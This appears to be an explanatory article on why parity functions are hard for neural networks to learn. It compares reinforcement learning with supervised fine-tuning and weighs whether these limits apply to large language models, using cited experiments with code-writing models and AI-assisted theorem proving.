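A model can learn intermediate steps by supervised fine-tuning, which compares its output with a correct chain, or by reinforcement learning, which samples outputs from the model and makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on parity, AND and OR of k bits, using the same tree of pairs as Kim and Suzuki.

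Reinforcement learning with a reward for every step provably learns all levels of the tree in one update. Supervised fine-tuning without teacher forcing learns one level per update, so a parity on 32 bits takes five updates.

For example, the four-bit input (+1, −1, −1, −1) has correct intermediate results −1 and +1, and the answer is −1. Suppose the untrained model writes +1 and +1 as its intermediate results. Supervised training computes its labels from the input, so the label for the answer is still −1, and the model would incorrectly learn that +1 and +1 multiply to −1. The step reward instead checks each step against what the model wrote, so it rewards the answer +1. That answer is wrong for this input but follows the correct multiplication rule, so the second level can improve while the first is still at chance.

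The difference therefore comes from the feedback, not from the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning. Supervised training with teacher forcing also learns every level at once, because the earlier steps the model is given are always correct. Reinforcement learning can become as slow as supervised training without teacher forcing if it rewards each step for matching a label computed from the original input.

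One update is enough only because it can be very large. For a parity in a 64-bit input, each bit starts with 1/64 of the attention on the first level. Under Lyu and colleagues' formula, an update of size 1 gives the two correct bits 19 percent of the attention between them, and one of size 3 gives them 93 percent.

They also show that rewarding only the final answer does not help with a random parity, because the 2017 bound on the variance of the gradient holds for the expected reward as well as the loss.

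The positive results concern a simplified model with built-in advantages. Its activation function already computes the right two-bit function, and a mask lets each level use only the results of the previous one. Lyu and colleagues treat the mask as a stand-in for what pretraining would provide. The analysis uses gradients averaged over all inputs, so it does not show how many training examples the model needs.

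### When worked examples are rare

In practice, a model may see a few worked solutions among many bare answers. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using the parity of all 50 input bits. A fraction p of the training examples included the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. They first trained a transformer to predict the next token, as in language model pretraining.

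When p was below about one third, the model's most likely answer was no better than a guess, even after more than 10 million examples. Above one third, it soon answered perfectly. The threshold follows from a short calculation. The model quickly learns the running parity from the long examples, but it can't learn to give the 50-bit parity in one step, so its short answers are coin flips. Long answers always start with x₁, and half of the short ones do so by chance. After the model has written x₁, the relative weights are therefore

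p for continuing the chain, and (1 − p)/2 for stopping.

A model that always picks the most likely next token continues only if p > (1 − p)/2, or p > ⅓. Below that threshold, it writes x₁ and stops, so it is right only half the time even though it has learned the correct method.

Reinforcement learning fixes this quickly. The long answers are nearly always correct and the short ones only half the time, so rewarding correct answers doubles the odds of a long answer in each round. At p = 0.25, one round raises the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so 40 percent of answers are long, which is above the threshold. If one example in a thousand is long, nine rounds are enough. In the experiments with p = 0.25, accuracy rose from 50 to 100 percent after a handful of sequences, and the typical answer grew from one token to 50. Rewarding only the final answer was usually enough.

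Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the combined training takes polynomial time for a simpler model, a series of linear predictors, as long as the long examples are not exponentially rare. The proof uses a reward that checks the whole chain. In the transformer experiments, reinforcement learning could also fail if it started too early in pretraining.

This is consistent with the hardness result of Lyu and colleagues for final-answer rewards, because their result concerns a model whose weights contain no information about the target parity. Here, pretraining has already taught the model the chain for this parity. The reward only has to distinguish long answers from short ones, and the final answer is enough for that.

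### What has to be known in advance

These methods remove the obstacle to learning parity by supplying information that the final labels on uniform inputs contain but that averages over them hide. Each method has a drawback. The step rewards of Lyu and colleagues require a checker built with knowledge of which two tokens each step combines. On the first level, those tokens are the relevant bits, so building the checker requires already knowing S. Labelled chains for a hidden parity have the same problem, because comparing their steps with the input reveals S.

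Training on sparse inputs first requires less prior knowledge, since one can sort a dataset by the number of −1s without knowing S or even k. But the method relies on parity being simple when nearly all the bits are +1, and on the dataset containing such inputs with correct labels. For a Hamming mixture, the same ordering leads the network to learn the wrong set of bits.

With reinforcement learning after pretraining, nobody has to label the steps of the model's own answers or mark which training examples contain a good method. The worked solutions can also be much rarer than one in three, but they can't be absent, since a round of reinforcement learning can only amplify answers that the model already produces. If one answer in a thousand is a long worked solution, the model has to write about a thousand answers to produce one. A model that had never seen a running parity and wrote 50 random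 signs would produce the correct chain with probability 2^−50, or about one in 10^15. Even if it did, the reward for the final answer would not distinguish that chain from the half of all random chains that end in the right sign.

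## Whether these limits apply to large language models

The theorems so far concern networks that start from random weights and see a single kind of example. A large language model also starts from random weights, but it trains on trillions of words of text, usually goes through reinforcement learning as well, and can write out its reasoning or run code before it answers. To conclude from parity that some abilities are out of reach for such a model, one needs four premises:

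1. Training a large model behaves like a statistical query algorithm, which learns only from averages over many examples.
2. Some abilities that people want from a model contain a part that, like parity, gives no signal until the model has all of it.
3. The training data do not supply the intermediate steps of that part.
4. The trained model cannot work out the answer when someone uses it.

The conclusion that more training of the same kind will never produce those abilities follows only if all four premises hold for the same ability.

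### Premise 1: training uses only averages

Developers usually train large language models on batches of up to millions of tokens and do much of the arithmetic in 16 bits or fewer. Both practices make the limits more likely to apply, because large batches and coarse rounding bring SGD closer to learning only what statistical queries can learn. But training software often sums gradients at higher precision than it computes them.

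Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, prove a related bound that holds for any batch size. Their model of training updates one weight per step, using fresh examples and rounding each example's gradient to b binary digits before averaging. Learning a parity on k of d bits this way takes at least on the order of √C(d, k)/2^b examples, or about a trillion for 50 of 100 bits and b = 8. The bound does not apply directly to large language models, because their training updates all the weights at once and each example yields billions of rounded numbers instead of one.

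No theorem shows that these limits apply to real training. Shoshani and Shamir point out that ordinary gradient descent does not face the worst-case errors that the statistical query bound assumes, so the bound does not carry over as it stands. Abbe and Sandon's *On the universality of deep learning* goes further and uses specially built networks to separate deep learning from statistical query algorithms.

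In practice, ordinary training looks much more like the premise. Singhal and colleagues trained a language model with 75 million parameters on 100,000 examples of a parity on ten of 100 bits. It fitted more than 99 percent of the training examples but got only 50.7 percent of new ones right. The gradients therefore carried enough information about individual examples for the network to memorize them, but it did not combine them into the rule, even though 100,000 examples are far more than elimination needs. Three pretrained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 200 examples, also stayed at 50 to 51 percent on every parity tested. This is weak evidence that pretraining does not help, since gradient descent would need around 10,000 examples even for a parity on three of 100 bits.

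### Premise 2: no signal until complete

Little is known about how often natural tasks contain a part like parity. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) made the closest measurements in *ProxySPEX*, which studies which combinations of inputs drive a trained model's output. They masked random words in a film review of several hundred words and recorded how positive the model judged the rest to be. Each word is then one bit, visible or masked, and the model's score is a function of those bits, so it has a Fourier expansion.

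Researchers took each set of words with a large Fourier coefficient in a model's output, removed one word at a time, and measured how often the smaller set also had a large coefficient. Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The first three sets score 1, and {1, 3} scores 1/2 because {3} is missing, so the average is 7/8. For film reviews and for images with captions, the average was consistently above 80 percent. A parity on ten words would score zero, because its only nonzero coefficient belongs to the full set of ten. The models' outputs therefore had the staircase structure that gradient descent can follow. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) also reports that a small set of strong interactions dominates the predictions of several open language models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

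Both studies examined what models had learned rather than what the tasks contain. If judging reviews depended partly on a parity-like function, training would probably have missed that part, and the measurement would look the same as if it didn't exist.

Another argument is that real problems are learnable because they break down into simpler operations, as a computer program does. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay from January 2026, defends this view with theorems about functions that deep networks represent compactly and shallow ones do not. But parity also has a very short program, a loop that flips a sign. Simple steps do not make a function learnable if none of them improves the prediction until all of them are in place. The essay leaves open how gradient descent could find programs efficiently.

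Dmitry Vaintrob argues on the forum LessWrong that the parity result matters even if it sets no limit on what language models can do. Some researchers view training as approximate Bayesian inference, in which a network ends up at the solutions that the data make most probable. Parity is a counterexample, because a Bayesian learner that starts with all parities on 30 bits equally likely assigns almost all its probability to the right one after 40 examples. A network trained by gradient descent still predicts no better than chance at that point.

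Vaintrob traces the difference to a missing "incremental pathway". No simpler function predicts a parity even slightly, so training has nothing to build on. On this view, a network can learn an algorithm only if it can assemble it from pieces that each reduce the loss and that training can find without exceptional luck. If language models face problems like parity, they probably solve them by roundabout methods that training could reach, rather than by the best method that fits the data. Anyone reverse-engineering a network should then expect to find traces of the steps training took.

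Vaintrob presents this as conditional, since it is unclear how many real tasks resemble parity. The claim in the post that learning is impossible for every choice of initial weights and batch size is too strong, because the networks specially built by Abbe and Sandon are counterexamples. The point about Bayesian inference still holds, because it only requires ordinary networks to fail.

### Premise 3: no steps in the data

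For skills that people already have, this premise is usually false. Textbooks, worked solutions and computer code are full of intermediate steps, and labelled steps make even dense parities learnable. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) explains why a model needs relatively little of this material. If the next token of a solution depends only on the last c tokens, a model has to learn only which token can follow each short context, and it can chain these transitions into solutions it has never seen.

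For a vocabulary of 50 tokens and c = 2, their theorem guarantees that a set of solutions exists with at most 63,750 transitions but more than 10^26 complete paths. Yet about 1.3 million random paths are enough, on average, to cover the transitions in 95 percent of all paths. In their experiments, small transformers trained on as few as one path in 10^11 could reproduce more than 95 percent of the paths.

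Much of the reasoning that language models do seems to depend only on the question and the most recent steps. Nadgir and colleagues gave two open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, only the question and a sliding window of their latest reasoning, less than a tenth as long as their average reasoning text. The models kept at least 90 percent of their usual accuracy on grade-school mathematics, 80 percent on competition problems and 65 percent on graduate-level science questions. Computing a running parity is an extreme case, since each step needs only the previous result and one new bit.

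However, the steps have to be visible. In another experiment, Nadgir and colleagues cut each training sequence into blocks and renamed the tokens in every block by a fixed rule, so that a 4 might become a 1 in the second block. The renaming loses no information, and a learner that undid it would need no extra data. The transformers instead learned the steps as written, and needed about as many examples as if every block had its own transitions.

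Reinforcement learning does not necessarily fill this gap. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a chain of parities, in which nearly every target in a sequence is a parity of three bits. Supervised fine-tuning on a number of examples proportional to the length of the chain does no better than guessing on these targets, and adding standard reinforcement learning does not fix this. Training works if the model is shown part of a correct solution and completes the rest, but this requires a known solution, which unsolved problems don't have.

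### Premise 4: no way to work it out later

A model that fails to learn a parity through training may still be able to solve one, because a model trained on text about linear algebra can write a program to find the rule behind labelled examples. Singhal and colleagues tested this with 200 random strings of 100 bits, labelled by a hidden rule. They showed the model half of the labelled strings and gave it up to five attempts to write a short Python function that reproduced the labels. They used the other half to pick the best attempt. The prompt did not mention parity.

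These are the accuracies on new strings, in percent:

| Method | All 100 bits | First 50 bits | 3 random bits | 10 random bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, best of three small models | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| GPT-5 predicts each label, no code | 82 | 66 | 47 | 47 |
| GPT-5 predicts each label, can run code | 99 | 88 | 75 | 79 |
| GPT-5 writes a function, cannot run code | 100 | 51 | 50 | 50 |
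| GPT-5 writes a function, can run code | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a function, can run code | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For the parity on ten bits, the model solved a system of linear equations modulo 2, according to a published log of its search. With 100 random equations in 100 unknowns, elimination leaves at most two candidates about 87 percent of the time, and when there are two, the wrong one rarely involves as few as ten bits.

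Elimination by hand would take a few hundred thousand single-bit additions, but Singhal and colleagues capped each answer at 20,000 tokens. This may explain why GPT-5 failed on the random sets without code. It does not explain why the model failed when the set was the first 50 bits, because it could have guessed that set and checked the guess by counting.

Access to code is not enough if the model uses it to train a predictor. Singhal and colleagues also ran GPT-5 inside two agent systems that build machine learning models. One of them, AIDE-ML, stayed at 49 to 50 percent accuracy on all four parities. GPT-5 succeeded when it searched for a rule and failed when it handed the data to a standard learning method.

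The successes also extend beyond parities of input bits. In one task, each bit first changes according to its neighbours. New bit i is x_{i−1} XOR (x_i OR x_{i+1}), with zeros beyond both ends, and the label is the parity of the new string. Working this out modulo 2 gives

label = (number of separate runs of ones) + (first bit) + (last bit).

Counting runs involves products of adjacent bits, so Gaussian elimination on the raw bits fails. GPT-5 tried a linear rule and abandoned it. It then searched through features it designed, such as the edge bits and the number of changes from 0 to 1, and found a rule that was right on every test string. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 53 percent accuracy.

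Results are much worse without code or written reasoning. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) describes transformers that learned to infer several classes of functions from examples in their input but stayed at chance on parities, even with only two relevant bits out of ten. Ordinary feedforward networks trained by gradient descent on the same number of examples learned these parities almost perfectly.

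Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, tested five pretrained language models on an easier problem, in which the prompt states the rule. With reasoning switched off, none could reliably compute either the parity or the majority of 128 bits. Yet a small transformer trained from scratch learned majority at every length tested, so missing gradient signals alone cannot explain the language models' failure on parity.

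Models do less well when they have to choose their own experiments. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) let 19 models probe hidden systems, including Boolean circuits, for 10 or 20 turns. For circuits, the model picked the inputs and saw the output of every gate, so it received the intermediate results that a parity label leaves out. Across all six kinds of system, the best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged more than 70 percent on most easy cases and about 40 percent on most hard ones. Yin and colleagues attribute the failures to poor planning in choosing inputs. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

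These limits still apply to language models when no efficient learning method is known. For example, if a quarter of the labels are wrong, Gaussian elimination no longer recovers a parity function, and the running time of the best known algorithms grows almost exponentially with the number of bits. A language model that writes programs has no faster known algorithm to use.

### What AI proofs of major theorems imply

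On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, so a computer can check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

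This is consistent with the lower bounds, which limit how much averaged gradients reveal about a hidden function when the learner sees only random inputs and labels. A model looking for a proof is given the statement and searches after training. It can also test partial results, because Lean accepts or rejects each lemma separately, whereas a guess that includes only 29 of a parity's 30 bits predicts the labels no better than chance.

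The lower bounds also do not predict AI systems' success in proving theorems, because they do not cover how well a trained model can search.

The proof counts against the conclusion of the four-premise argument. Claude reached a complete proof that nobody had written out before, although Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The steps of such a proof can also become training data for later models, so premise 3 may hold for an ability one year and fail the next.

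### A curiosity or a real limit

There is a good case that the parity results have little relevance beyond random data. Problems with uniform random bits and an arbitrary hidden set are rare outside cryptography. Text includes the steps for most skills that people know how to teach, and a model that can run code can recover a noiseless hidden parity from a couple of hundred examples.

These limits may be real for large language models when a problem has structure that nobody has broken into steps. Experiments with renamed tokens and chains of parities suggest that training does not find these steps unaided. Search during inference can make up for this, but only if the model tries the right family of rules. Gaussian elimination helped because parity belongs to a family that mathematicians solved long ago.

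Neither route works on one of the tasks that Singhal and colleagues set. The label was the parity of the 256 output bits of SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function, applied to the input. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stayed at 50 percent accuracy, even with code. The rule takes a few lines of Python, and a model that guessed it could confirm it on the 200 examples in a fraction of a second. But a nearly correct guess is no more accurate than a random one, and the examples don't help a model narrow down which function to try.
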